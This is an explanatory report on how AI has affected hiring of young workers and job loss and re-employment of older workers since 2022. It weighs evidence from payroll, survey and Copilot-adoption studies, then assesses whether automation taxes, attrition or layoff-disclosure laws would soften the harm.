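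## Whose jobs AI has affected since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI seems to have harmed young and older workers in different ways. Employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for jobs whose tasks AI does well. Older workers have mostly kept such jobs, but those who lose them take longer to find new ones. Studies of the two groups can seem to contradict each other because they count different events.

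Few companies openly replace staff with AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. Even if all of them were in the United States, that is about 5,000 a month, compared with roughly 200,000 Americans displaced each month in 2023–25. But the count leaves out hiring freezes and workers who retire or quit and are not replaced. It also depends on what companies choose to announce. Employers cited AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October, and the technology's real effect is very unlikely to have changed that much in five months.

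### How researchers measure exposure to AI

Since announcements are unreliable, most researchers compare occupations by their AI exposure, a score for how many of an occupation's tasks AI can perform or speed up. Some scores come from people or AI models judging, task by task, what a language model could do. Others come from records of what people ask AI to do. The AI company Anthropic, for example, publishes an index of how often people use its Claude models for each occupation's tasks. It also estimates how often they hand a task over completely and how often they work on it with Claude.

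A job can have a high AI exposure score without being at risk. Legal assistants, lawyers and judges have very similar exposure, because all three find information, read difficult texts and write technical ones. Pizzinelli and Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, argue that AI is much more likely to replace the assistants. Clients want a lawyer who takes responsibility for advice, and few people would accept a verdict from an unsupervised machine.

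### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

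Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Exposed employment therefore stood at 89 percent of its starting level, when it would have reached 110 percent had it kept pace:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Nearly half of the 19 percent shortfall is job growth that never happened, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of young workers lost their jobs. The shortfall has widened since July 2025, when it was 15 percent.

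Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers. In the two most exposed groups, employment among people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations still rose by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall.

The gap opened through hiring, as separation rates after 2022 fell at least as much for young people in exposed jobs as for those in other jobs. Base pay changed little with exposure, but the records omit bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some of these jobs.

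The decline was also largest in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. For each standard deviation increase in automation, employment fell by about 10 percent among workers aged 22 to 25, about 4 percent among those aged 26 to 30, and under 1 percent among those over 40. In occupations where people more often work together with AI, employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster. Higher interest rates, another common explanation for weak hiring, would not obviously produce this pattern.

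Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. One reason is that employment in exposed occupations was already following a different trend. Young people's employment in these occupations boomed during the pandemic, rising 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen about 30 points on the same measure. The end of the boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not easily the other 17, which came after exposed jobs had returned to their earlier relative position in late 2022.

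Education is harder to account for. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and adjusting for this halves the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth, from 18 to 9 percent. In a second version of the sample, the estimate falls from 19 to 6 percent and is no longer statistically significant. If graduate jobs shrank for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller figures are more accurate. But if AI is best at work that universities prepare people for, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

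The decline is also smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 percent in the ADP sample but only 2 percent in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, with gaps of more than 20 percent in both. They differ mainly in education, health and public administration. The 19 percent figure therefore describes office work at established firms better than it describes the whole economy.

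Other records suggest that the direction is right. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares employment among people aged 22 to 24 with employment among those aged 35 to 44, both in the fifth of American industries most exposed to generative AI and in the rest. Relative to the year before ChatGPT, young people's employment in exposed industries was about 7 percent lower between early 2023 and mid-2025, and about 14 percent lower in the second half of 2025.

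### Whether AI caused the fall in hiring

The strongest evidence that AI reduced junior hiring comes from software. Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can mislead, because early adopters tend to be larger and were already hiring more. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, avoided this problem by studying 5,414 large firms that already paid for GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code. GitHub launched its AI coding assistant, Copilot, for businesses in January 2023. Firms tended to buy it when their existing contract came up for review, and they had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so the timing was close to random.

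A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for one, and it hired 7.6 percent fewer technical workers a month. If the review affected hiring only through Copilot, a fifth of the firms account for the whole drop and must have cut hiring by roughly a third. Raymond and Dillon's quarterly estimate is a 29 percent fall, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 60 percent to a rise of about 9 percent.

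Firms that adopted Copilot because of a review hired about 40 percent fewer junior software engineers. Their hiring of experienced engineers was stable, but the recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and more often held a higher degree. The decline appeared only in junior jobs that consisted largely of coding, a pattern that an exposure score for a whole occupation would miss.

Departures did not rise detectably, and the data rule out an increase of more than about 12 percent. In this respect, the firms have so far resembled German factories that use robots more than employers that lay people off.

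Hiring of accountants at the same firms did not fall after a review, so a general hiring freeze is an unlikely explanation. But Raymond and Dillon calculate that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022. AI has contributed to young programmers' difficulties, but it was probably not the largest cause during the study period, which ended in June 2025. Some of the people these firms turned away may also have found work at smaller firms.

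Remote work is a rival explanation, because jobs people can do from home are often ones AI can do, and new recruits are harder to train remotely. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler, who found that the link between AI exposure and hiring shrinks sharply, often to nothing, after accounting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar test on the payroll records and still found a link with AI. The Copilot study is more persuasive than either, because the date of a software contract is unrelated to who works from home.

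### Older workers who stop working

Sanzenbacher (2026) asks in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?* whether Americans aged 55 and over have become more likely to leave work. He used the US government's monthly household survey, which interviews the same people a year apart, to check whether those who had a job at a first interview between 2014 and April 2025 still had one at the second. His AI exposure score runs from 0 to 100 and combines three earlier measures: the tasks that language models could speed up, the tasks that suit machine learning, and the human abilities that AI can imitate.

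Before ChatGPT, older people in jobs exposed to AI were less likely to stop working than similar people in other jobs. An exposure score one standard deviation (18 points) higher was associated with a yearly exit rate 0.55 percentage points lower. After ChatGPT, the exit rate at the higher score rose by 0.50 points relative to the lower one, which nearly closed the gap. Moves into unemployment rose by 0.28 points.

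| Occupation | Predicted yearly exits before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

These are predictions from each occupation's score, so they don't measure how many older programmers actually left. Even after the predicted increase, programmers are less likely than painters to stop working.

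More than half of the extra exits led to unemployment, and the share who said they had retired barely rose, which suggests that many of the recent leavers wanted to keep working. By contrast, when computers spread, older workers who lacked the new skills mostly left the labour force directly.

Sanzenbacher counts a result as significant if chance alone would produce it less than one time in ten, whereas many economists require one in twenty. The study also has no younger comparison group, and exits may have risen just as much among 35-year-olds in exposed jobs. The result therefore shows that older workers have been affected, but not that they fare worse than the young. Sanzenbacher adds that cuts in government research spending may have hit exposed jobs especially hard.

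### Finding another job

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman Sachs economist Pierfrancesco Mei used the government's survey of displaced workers to study more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. Those displaced from AI-exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers. The return to full-time work took about five weeks longer for people aged 35 and over and about three weeks longer for younger people.

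The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs on the way and were less likely to need a second job afterwards. Mei found similar differences in earlier waves of technological change. Over the ten years after losing a job to technology, workers who were young, college-educated or living in cities lost about half as much in earnings as others. Workers with shorter tenure also did better, probably because fewer of their skills were specific to the old occupation.

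The difference of two weeks between the age groups is small, and the older group includes everyone from 35 to retirement. "AI-displaced" here means having lost a job in an exposed occupation for any reason. Mei also estimates that these workers were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year after losing their jobs. That figure is less certain than the estimate of extra weeks, because the latest survey took place in January 2026, when hardly anyone displaced in 2025 had been out of work for a full year.

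### Why the findings are compatible

Each of these studies starts with different people and records a different event.

| Who the researchers follow | What they record | What they compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone on the payroll at a fixed set of firms | How many people of each age have a job | The same age group in less exposed jobs | 19% shortfall at ages 22–25, no comparable gap for experienced workers |
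| People aged 55 and over who have a job | Whether they are out of work a year later | Less exposed jobs, before and after ChatGPT | 0.50 points more exits for each standard deviation of exposure |
| People who have lost a job | How long they take to find full-time work | Other displaced workers | Five extra weeks at 35 and over, three below 35 |

If a 23-year-old never gets a first job, this shows up only in the payroll figures, as a lower headcount. A 58-year-old's job loss shows up in the other two studies, but the payroll total doesn't change if the firm replaces that worker with another 58-year-old.

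Suppose a group of firms employs 1,000 people aged 55 and over in jobs exposed to AI, and a third of those who lose their jobs are still out of work at the end of the year.

| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Retire or stop working for other reasons | 100 | 100 |
| Move to another employer by choice | 60 | 45 |
| Lose their jobs | 30 | 45 |
| **All departures** | **190** | **190** |
| Newly hired, or turn 55 in the job | 190 | 190 |
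| **Employed at the end of the year** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Job losers still out of work | 10 | 15 |

Job losses rise by half, but the number of older workers and the number of departures are the same in both years, so a payroll study would show no change. Among the original 1,000 people, however, the share out of work a year later rises from 11.0 to 11.5 percent, an increase of the size Sanzenbacher found. The fall in voluntary moves is realistic because hiring has slowed at every age and people change jobs less when there are fewer openings.

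Slower re-employment could also raise Sanzenbacher's figure without any extra layoffs. If 30 of the 1,000 lose their jobs at an even pace over the year, about 11.5 are out of work at year's end if each search takes 20 weeks, and about 14.4 if it takes 25. The longer search adds about 0.3 percentage points, close to the 0.28-point rise in unemployment. The match may be a coincidence, because Goldman measured the extra five weeks against other displaced workers, not against the years before ChatGPT. Still, the exits and the longer searches may be partly the same problem.

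The payroll study could also have missed an effect of this size on older workers. In Sanzenbacher's data, the exposure scores of the most exposed fifth of workers are at least 40 points, or more than two standard deviations, above those of the least exposed fifth. That implies at least one extra exit a year for every 100 workers, or around four over three and a half years if nobody replaced them. For workers aged 50 and over, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate a gap of 1 percent between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way.

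The Copilot study suggests why experienced people can be secure in their jobs yet struggle to find new ones. Firms with Copilot kept their senior engineers and filled as many senior posts from within as before, but hired about 13 percent fewer senior engineers from outside.

### Why experience may protect workers

The usual explanation relies on the difference between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach, such as tax rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words, like a negotiator's sense of when the other side is about to give way. Language models learn mostly from text, so they are better at supplying codified knowledge, which is also most of the knowledge a new graduate has.

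Brynjolfsson and colleagues found weak support in payroll records for the idea that AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge gained through experience. Occupations that rely more on codified knowledge had slower growth in entry-level jobs, but the link is no longer significant after accounting for education. Occupations that rely on tacit knowledge had faster growth in jobs for mid-career and senior workers, and that link remains significant after the same adjustment. Experience may protect people without degrees less well, since in occupations with few graduates the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to workers aged up to 30.

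Pay offers a more direct test. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, studied how much each additional year of experience adds to American wages. They expect AI to change this return in two opposite ways:

Δr(X) = Δθ × g(X) − ΔΩ × q′(X)

- X is the number of years since the worker left school, and Δr(X) is the change in what one more year adds to pay.
- g(X) is how quickly judgement grows with practice, which is fastest early in a career. Δθ is how much more that judgement is worth once codified knowledge is cheap.
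- q′(X) is how much know-how tied to older tools a worker picks up each year, and ΔΩ is the share of its value that AI destroys.

Researchers compared the most and least exposed quarters of occupations before and after ChatGPT, using survey data to June 2026. In exposed occupations, the return to a year of experience rose by 0.26 percentage points for people three years into their careers and fell by 0.12 points for people 25 years in. The change turns negative at about 18 years into a career. The return to a year of schooling fell by 0.55 points, from about 7.5.

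The latest year of experience adds less to pay at 25 years than it used to, but the earlier years add more, so people in their late forties still earn more relative to beginners than before. Adding up the changes along the line that Levy Yeyati and colleagues fitted gives a gain relative to a beginner of about 2.4 percent for someone with 25 years' experience and about 2.8 percent for someone with 18. On these estimates, employers value experience more than before, but the gain peaks around the age of 40. Part of the early rise may come from selection, if employers now take on only the strongest young applicants.

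Older workers may also have jobs that are less at risk from AI. Pizzinelli and Tavares split exposed occupations into those AI is likely to assist and those it is likely to replace. They considered, for example, how much a job involves face-to-face contact, responsibility for mistakes and unstructured decisions. Among American men with the same level of education, those aged 55 and over are more likely than younger men to work in jobs that AI is likely to assist, and the same pattern holds for women. The overall difference between ages is smaller because younger generations have more degrees, and graduates are more likely to have such jobs.

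This classification is a forecast about what customers and employers will accept, and a worker who can't use AI well may not benefit from AI. The classification also describes people who still have a job. Between 2010 and 2019, about 27 percent of young unemployed graduates found work each month, compared with 18 percent of those aged 55 and over. At those rates, the average search lasts 3.7 months for the younger group and 5.6 months for the older one. An older lawyer may therefore be less likely than a young legal assistant to lose a job to AI, but worse off if it happens.

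### Little effect in Europe so far

The best-known study that found no effect is by Humlum and Vestergaard, who linked Danish surveys about chatbot use to official records in 2025. Many workers used chatbots and their tasks had changed, but average earnings and hours had not, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that this is compatible with their own results, because gains at one stage of a career can offset losses at another. The Danish result is strong evidence against a large early effect on the typical worker, but much weaker evidence about people who had not yet found a first job.

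International organisations are also cautious about blaming AI. According to *The Capability Transfer* (2026), the OECD found that a smaller share of young people had jobs in 2026 than in 2024, and that people aged 55 to 64 accounted for two-thirds of the growth in employment. That looks like the American pattern, but the OECD thinks language models played only a limited part in young people's difficulties. The European Central Bank attributes weak employment in the euro area to the business cycle.

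The International Labour Organization classes 6.1 percent of young people's jobs as highly susceptible to disruption by AI. In the ADP sample, about 57 percent of workers aged 22 to 25 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations. Much of the difference probably comes from the use of different cutoffs, so neither figure is a forecast of how many jobs will be lost.

### Whether the protection will last

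Much of the evidence that experience protects workers comes from a time when AI mostly answered questions and suggested lines of code. During the study period, Copilot completed functions and explained existing code, but a senior engineer still had to plan the work, divide it up and check the result. AI agents now do more of this work and take on much longer tasks. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) analysed about two quadrillion tokens, the small units of text that language models process, from a service offering more than 400 models. Agents accounted for more than half of those tokens.

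If tacit knowledge protects senior workers, that protection depends on AI remaining worse at judgement than at facts and rules. An agent that works on a company's projects for months could learn from the company's records which clients need watching or which parts of the software tend to break. Levy Yeyati and colleagues assume that AI supplies codified knowledge, but they note that other economists have built models in which it supplies tacit knowledge. If it does, experience could lose value quickly, and people with 20 or 30 years in one occupation would have the most to lose, as such workers did when earlier technologies made their skills obsolete.

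Some experience should keep its value for longer, especially where the law or customers require a person to be responsible for the outcome. For example, a hospital may still want a surgeon to be responsible for an operation that a machine has planned. But if agents do most of the work, one person can take responsibility for more of it, so employers may need fewer senior staff.

Fewer junior jobs could protect today's experienced workers for a time, because fewer people will be learning to replace them. But the shortage would harm today's 23-year-olds later, because those who miss out on entry-level work would reach mid-career without the experience that now protects people of that age. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a model by Ide in which beginners pick up tacit knowledge from experts more slowly when entry-level work is automated.

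Experienced workers may also have kept their jobs simply because employers find it easier to stop hiring than to dismiss people. That protection could end in a recession. Companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, according to Goldman Sachs research described in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The bank expects the present market, with little hiring and little firing, to last another year (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If the layoffs then come during a recession, older workers will be looking for jobs when the fewest employers are hiring. American payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to grow by 90,000, so employers may soon come under more pressure to dismiss experienced staff.

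## Whether slower AI deployment would reduce the harm

Slowing AI can mean limiting how capable AI systems become or limiting how fast employers use them to replace staff. In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a limit on capability, under which AI companies would agree how far their systems may exceed human ability. That would do little for a bookkeeper whose work AI can already do. Whether she loses her job this year or keeps it until she retires in ten years depends on how fast employers adopt AI, which can be slow even while the technology improves quickly.

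Lehr and Restrepo (2024) estimate in *Optimal Gradualism* that temporary taxes on automation would have helped Americans in routine jobs, but that slower technological progress would have brought no overall gain. The results differ because a small tax discourages only the uses of automation that save little money. If a machine does a $50,000-a-year job for $49,000, going without it costs society $1,000 a year. Slower progress also raises costs for a firm whose machine could have done the same job for $10,000, so society loses much more.

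### Shrinking an occupation without layoffs

The gentlest way to cut staff is attrition, in which employers don't replace people who retire or leave by choice. If 6 percent of the workers in an occupation leave it each year and employers hire nobody, the number left after t years is

Nₜ = N₀ × (1 − 0.06)ᵗ

where N₀ is the number at the start. The occupation halves in about 11 years without a single layoff. After three years, however, 83 of every 100 original workers are still there, so employers who want to halve it by then must lay off 33 of them.

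| Time taken to halve the occupation | Leave by themselves, per 100 | Laid off, per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 17 | 33 |
| 5 years | 27 | 23 |
| 8 years | 39 | 11 |
| 11 years | 49 | 1 |

(These figures assume that all layoffs come at the end. Spreading them evenly over three years would take about 35, because some of the people laid off early would have left anyway.)

How quickly an occupation shrinks through attrition depends heavily on the share of workers who leave each year. At 3 percent a year, the occupation takes 23 years to halve, and at 10 percent it takes less than seven. An occupation with many workers near retirement can therefore shrink quickly without layoffs. But people are less willing to leave when other jobs are scarce, so attrition slows if many occupations are shrinking at once.

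A hiring freeze protects existing workers but reduces openings for newcomers. Before the freeze, employers hired six people a year for every 100 workers. During an 11-year freeze, they hire none. If they instead lay off 33 people after three years and keep the occupation at half its original size, they need three recruits a year to replace leavers, or 24 over the next eight years. The 11-year freeze therefore prevents 33 layoffs but eliminates 24 openings.

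The freeze probably still does less harm. American men who lost long-held jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.71 years' pay on average. At that rate, the 33 workers would lose a total of 56 years' pay. The 24 newcomers would each have to lose well over two years' pay for the freeze to do as much harm. Americans who started work in the 1982 recession lost about 5 percent of their earnings up to age 50, which is worth less than a year's pay. Someone who can't become a bookkeeper may also do well in another job, as many young women did after telephone exchanges went automatic. That is less likely if AI closes off many occupations at the same time.

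To spare both groups, employers would have to automate jobs more slowly than people leave them. If the occupation shrank by 3 percent a year, employers could hire replacements for half of those who left, but the occupation would take 23 years to shrink by half.

### Workers who cannot borrow

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that firms automate too fast when displaced workers can't borrow. Many other economists accept that automation harms some workers but assume that firms automate at an efficient speed.

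In their model, workers in an automated occupation must wait for a chance to move to another one. Some then spend time unemployed or retraining, and all of them earn less than other workers in the new occupation because part of their skill doesn't transfer. Their income is lowest at the start and recovers later. They would like to borrow against their later income, but nobody will lend to them.

If firms can borrow at 4 percent, $1,000 now is worth the same to them as $1,480 in ten years. A displaced worker with a mortgage and no savings might want $3,000 in ten years in return for giving up $1,000 now. An investment that costs this worker $1,000 now and returns $2,000 in ten years would look worthwhile at the firms' interest rate but leave the worker worse off. Slowing automation raises displaced workers' income in the years when they need it most.

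Beraja and Zorzi calculate that the best policy would extend the half-life of automation from 16 to 22 years. Workers in automated jobs would gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers would lose 0.19 percent and new generations 0.08 percent. The overall gain would be 0.20 percent. They chose the weights on each group so that the government has no motive to redistribute, so this gain comes from efficiency alone.

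That gain is small, and its size is uncertain. An earlier version of Beraja and Zorzi's paper estimated it at 4 percent, 20 times the later figure. They also fitted their model to American wages since 1980, a period in which routine work was automated gradually. If AI halved employment in an occupation within three years, many more workers would run out of savings at once, so slowing deployment could be worth more.

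### How long a tax should last

Lehr and Restrepo reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume that workers leave disrupted jobs at a constant rate, and estimate that rate at 2.7 percent a year for routine jobs. At that rate, half the workers are still in those jobs after about 26 years. In the model, employers won't pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work, so a 10 percent tax on the machine keeps that person's pay 10 percent higher. The tax is worthwhile because an extra dollar matters more to someone whose income has fallen.

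One study estimates that automation cut routine workers' incomes by 12 percent between 1985 and 2000, and that their incomes had recovered by 2025. Over a lifetime, the harm was equivalent to losing 1 to 3 percent of consumption. A temporary tax on automation would have removed this loss and left these workers up to 1 percent better off.

They also studied Colombia, which cut its effective tariffs by 37.5 percent over two years starting in 1990. They estimate that tariffs should still have been a quarter of their initial level ten years later. A reform as quick as Colombia's would have made sense if workers in the affected industries had been moving to other jobs at a rate of 20 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 3 percent.

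In the model in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022), young people choose between routine and non-routine skills before they start work, while older workers have already chosen and can't switch. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government wants to help routine workers, but it can see what people earn, not what kind of work they do. If it is too generous to people on low incomes, a highly paid engineer could work a few hours a week and collect the same help. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the two kinds of work, which makes this less tempting and lets the government redistribute more.

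But the tax also makes routine work more attractive to the young, according to a VoxEU column. It therefore makes sense only while many of today's routine workers are still employed, and the best rate falls to zero once they have retired.

| Model | Best tax in the first decade | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | 7% | 3% in the second decade, 1% in the third, then zero |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Rises from 5% to 7% | Falls to about zero by year 25 |
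| Lehr and Restrepo, routine jobs | 7.5–10% | Falls to 1% after 35 years in one version |

The three models all support a modest, temporary tax partly because they all assume the government can't fully compensate the people who lose. If it could identify displaced workers and pay them enough, the best policy in all three would be not to slow automation.

Taxes this small might hardly slow AI deployment. A 10 percent tax can deter an employer from buying a robot that costs nearly as much as the worker it replaces. But if an AI system does a $60,000 job for $3,000 a year, the tax adds $300 and the employer still saves $56,700. The tax would matter more if it also covered the cost of reorganising the work around AI, which may be much higher than the cost of the software.

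### When the displaced workers are older

Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, asks how fast a country should automate when displaced workers differ in age. People who lose their jobs join a queue for retraining, which can handle only so many at a time. Congestion in the queue is

q = Φ ÷ (ρ × U)

Here Φ is the number of people losing their jobs each year, U is the number out of work, and ρ is the share of them that the system can retrain in a year. Faster automation raises Φ and makes the retraining queue more congested, so more people give up and leave the labour force permanently. Older workers retrain at 60 percent of the rate of younger ones and give up sooner.

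In the model's illustrative settings, 20 percent of younger workers and 12 percent of older workers in the queue complete retraining each year. If 3 percent of the older workers and none of the younger ones give up each year in a slow transition, then 12 ÷ (12 + 3), or 80 percent, of the older workers eventually retrain. If a rush raises the share of older workers giving up each year to 8 percent, only 60 percent of them eventually retrain, while all of the younger workers still do.

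The best speed is therefore lower when displaced workers are older. Levy Yeyati also proves that fast automation and an older workforce together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects, as long as there is a period when older workers give up and younger ones do not. If congestion gets so bad that younger workers give up too, the extra harm is spread more evenly.

Part of the result comes from a value judgement. The model weights an older worker's permanent exit from work one and a half times as heavily as a younger worker's. The opposite weighting is defensible, because someone who stops working at 30 loses many more years of pay than someone who stops at 58. This choice might affect the conclusion about the best deployment speed, but it doesn't affect the finding that older workers are harder to retrain.

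AI has so far mainly affected young people. Levy Yeyati shows that the conclusion holds even if early displacement falls more heavily on them, because older workers still recover less well when they are displaced later. But the model covers only people who have lost a job, not those who never got one, so it can't be used to compare the harm of being laid off at 55 with that of failing to find a first job at 22.

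More time helps existing workers change occupations only if they can learn the work that is growing. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares two periods in the United States. After 1900, both older and younger men moved into occupations that benefited from new manufacturing technology. After 1980, pay rose quickly in occupations that relied on computers and communications technology, but their share of employment hardly grew for 20 years. When it did grow, all the growth came from younger workers. The tasks in these occupations differed more from what older workers already did than the tasks in the earlier manufacturing occupations had.

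Adão and colleagues studied how fast workers adjust and did not test a policy of slowing technology down, but their results suggest that a few extra years could let a 50-year-old move into new work if it resembles the old. If it doesn't, delay would help mainly by letting that person stay in the old job until retirement, and it would have to last much longer.

### What delay costs

Delay means paying people to do work that a machine could do more cheaply. In the attrition example, taking 11 years instead of three to halve the occupation adds about 140 worker-years of employment per 100 original workers. Discounted at 5 percent, the wages for that extra work equal about 3.8 years' pay for each layoff avoided. A displaced worker loses about 1.7 years' pay, because most people earn something elsewhere afterward. If AI did the work equally well at no cost, delay would cost employers and their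 customers more than twice what it saved the workers.

Employers could make up the workers' losses in full and still come out ahead, which is a strong argument for compensation instead of delay, but nothing obliges them to do so. Once AI costs more than about 55 percent of a worker's salary, delay is the cheaper option. Lost pay also doesn't account for early deaths or the effects on families.

Delay would also hurt customers who would otherwise get cheaper legal advice, accounting or medical care. Some of them are poorer than the workers whom delay protects. A commentary published by AEI, a free-market think tank, argues that productivity growth of 5 or 6 percent a year would clearly be worth the disruption. At 5 percent, output per hour doubles in 14 years, compared with 23 years at the 3 percent of the internet boom. Such growth could pay for a great deal of help for displaced workers,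 but the average doesn't show who would receive the gains.

The Cato Institute (2026) objects that taxing computing power would hold down wages by discouraging investment. It cites a review in which 1 percent more capital per worker raises wages by about 3 percent. That looks roughly ten times too high, since the usual textbook model gives about 0.3 percent. More investment could plausibly raise wages for workers whom AI makes more productive, but not for those it replaces.

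Foreign competition limits what one country can do alone. If an insurer can't automate its claims department, it may send the work to a foreign firm that has automated it, or lose customers to a cheaper rival, and its staff then lose their jobs anyway. The risk is smaller for work that must be done in person, such as nursing or teaching. A tax could also cover AI services that companies buy abroad, although these are harder to detect than goods passing through a port. Even where governments can tax imports, the benefit may be small. Lehr and Restrepo estimate that Chinese competition did as much harm to the most exposed American workers as a 9.5 to 12 percent cut in consumption, and that the best import tax would have reduced that loss only to a little under 9 percent.

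A government must also decide what counts as automation. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, the president of the American Action Forum, asks "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). Software is even harder to define. An accountant who uses AI to serve twice as many clients may use as many tokens as a firm that replaces an accountant with AI, so a tax on tokens would fall equally on both. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, writing for Brookings, would tax AI that people consume directly differently from AI that firms use to produce other things. That protects investment, but it would spare much of the AI that replaces workers.

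Delay can also draw young people into declining work. If a tax keeps bookkeepers' pay high for ten years, a 22-year-old may train as a bookkeeper and lose the job at 40, when finding a new career is harder. A hiring freeze at least avoids this, because it sends young people elsewhere from the start. Publishing a timetable for lowering the tax would give young people some warning.

Delaying AI deployment may make the transition harder because the workforce ages in the meantime. Levy Yeyati finds that under realistic settings this effect is far too small to justify hurrying.

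### Laws that require employers to report AI layoffs

Most of the measures American states have adopted so far concern information. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that New York has asked employers since 2025 to disclose whether AI contributed to a mass layoff. In the first year, no employer said it had. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 job cuts that American employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21 percent of all announced cuts. Companies seem more willing to attribute job cuts to AI when they talk to investors than when they fill in an official form.

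A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 also requires employers to address AI in their layoff notices. California's version, SB 951, takes effect in July 2027, according to Giella. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) applies to workplaces with at least 75 employees that lay off 50 or more people within 30 days, close or move away. If AI is a substantial cause, the employer must name the type of AI system and list the jobs and tasks it is replacing.

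None of this will slow automation much. Employers in California already had to give 60 days' notice, and Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* confirms that the new law changes neither that period nor the penalties, which are at most $500 a day. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) shows that the bill once gave displaced workers at large employers first claim on other jobs there and required 90 days' notice, but even the longer notice would have delayed a layoff by only a month.

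The drafts also required employers to tell the state when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation. Legislators replaced this with a single report on hiring, due by January 2028. That leaves a serious gap, because most of AI's effect on young workers has appeared in hiring. New York may fill it. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) describes a bill that could require businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year on how AI affects their hiring. Giella reports that a bill in Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require private employers and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor when AI leads to layoffs.

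Dent (2026) reports in *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* that California has also restricted how companies use AI in dismissals. The law governs who or what makes the decision, but an employer can still abolish a job because AI now does the work.

### Taxes and union contracts

Taxes could change the pace of AI deployment, but most current American proposals aim mainly to raise money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the proceeds on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Its sponsor, Representative Greg Casar, also wants to make replacing people less profitable, and points out that an employer who replaces a worker with AI stops paying payroll tax on that worker's wages. The Tax Foundation replies that the tax code doesn't favour automation, because firms can deduct wages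 in full but can't always do so with equipment. Both are right about the tax rules, and whether those rules favour automation overall depends on how quickly firms can deduct spending on machines.

Senator Mark Kelly would tax technology companies to fund help for workers, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed excise taxes on automating technology and an end to full deductions for equipment. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists these approaches along with taxes that employers would pay directly, including one on layoffs.

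| Measure | What it makes more expensive | Likely effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on technology companies' profits | Owning an AI company | Almost none |
| Tax on tokens | Using AI for any purpose | Small unless the rate is high |
| Excise tax on automating technology | Replacing people with machines | Larger for costly robots than for cheap software |
| Tax on layoffs | Dismissing staff | Fewer layoffs and less hiring |

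Beraja and Zorzi note that South Korea reduced its tax credits for investment in automation and that Nevada taxes autonomous vehicles. Neither measure is a general tax on replacing workers.

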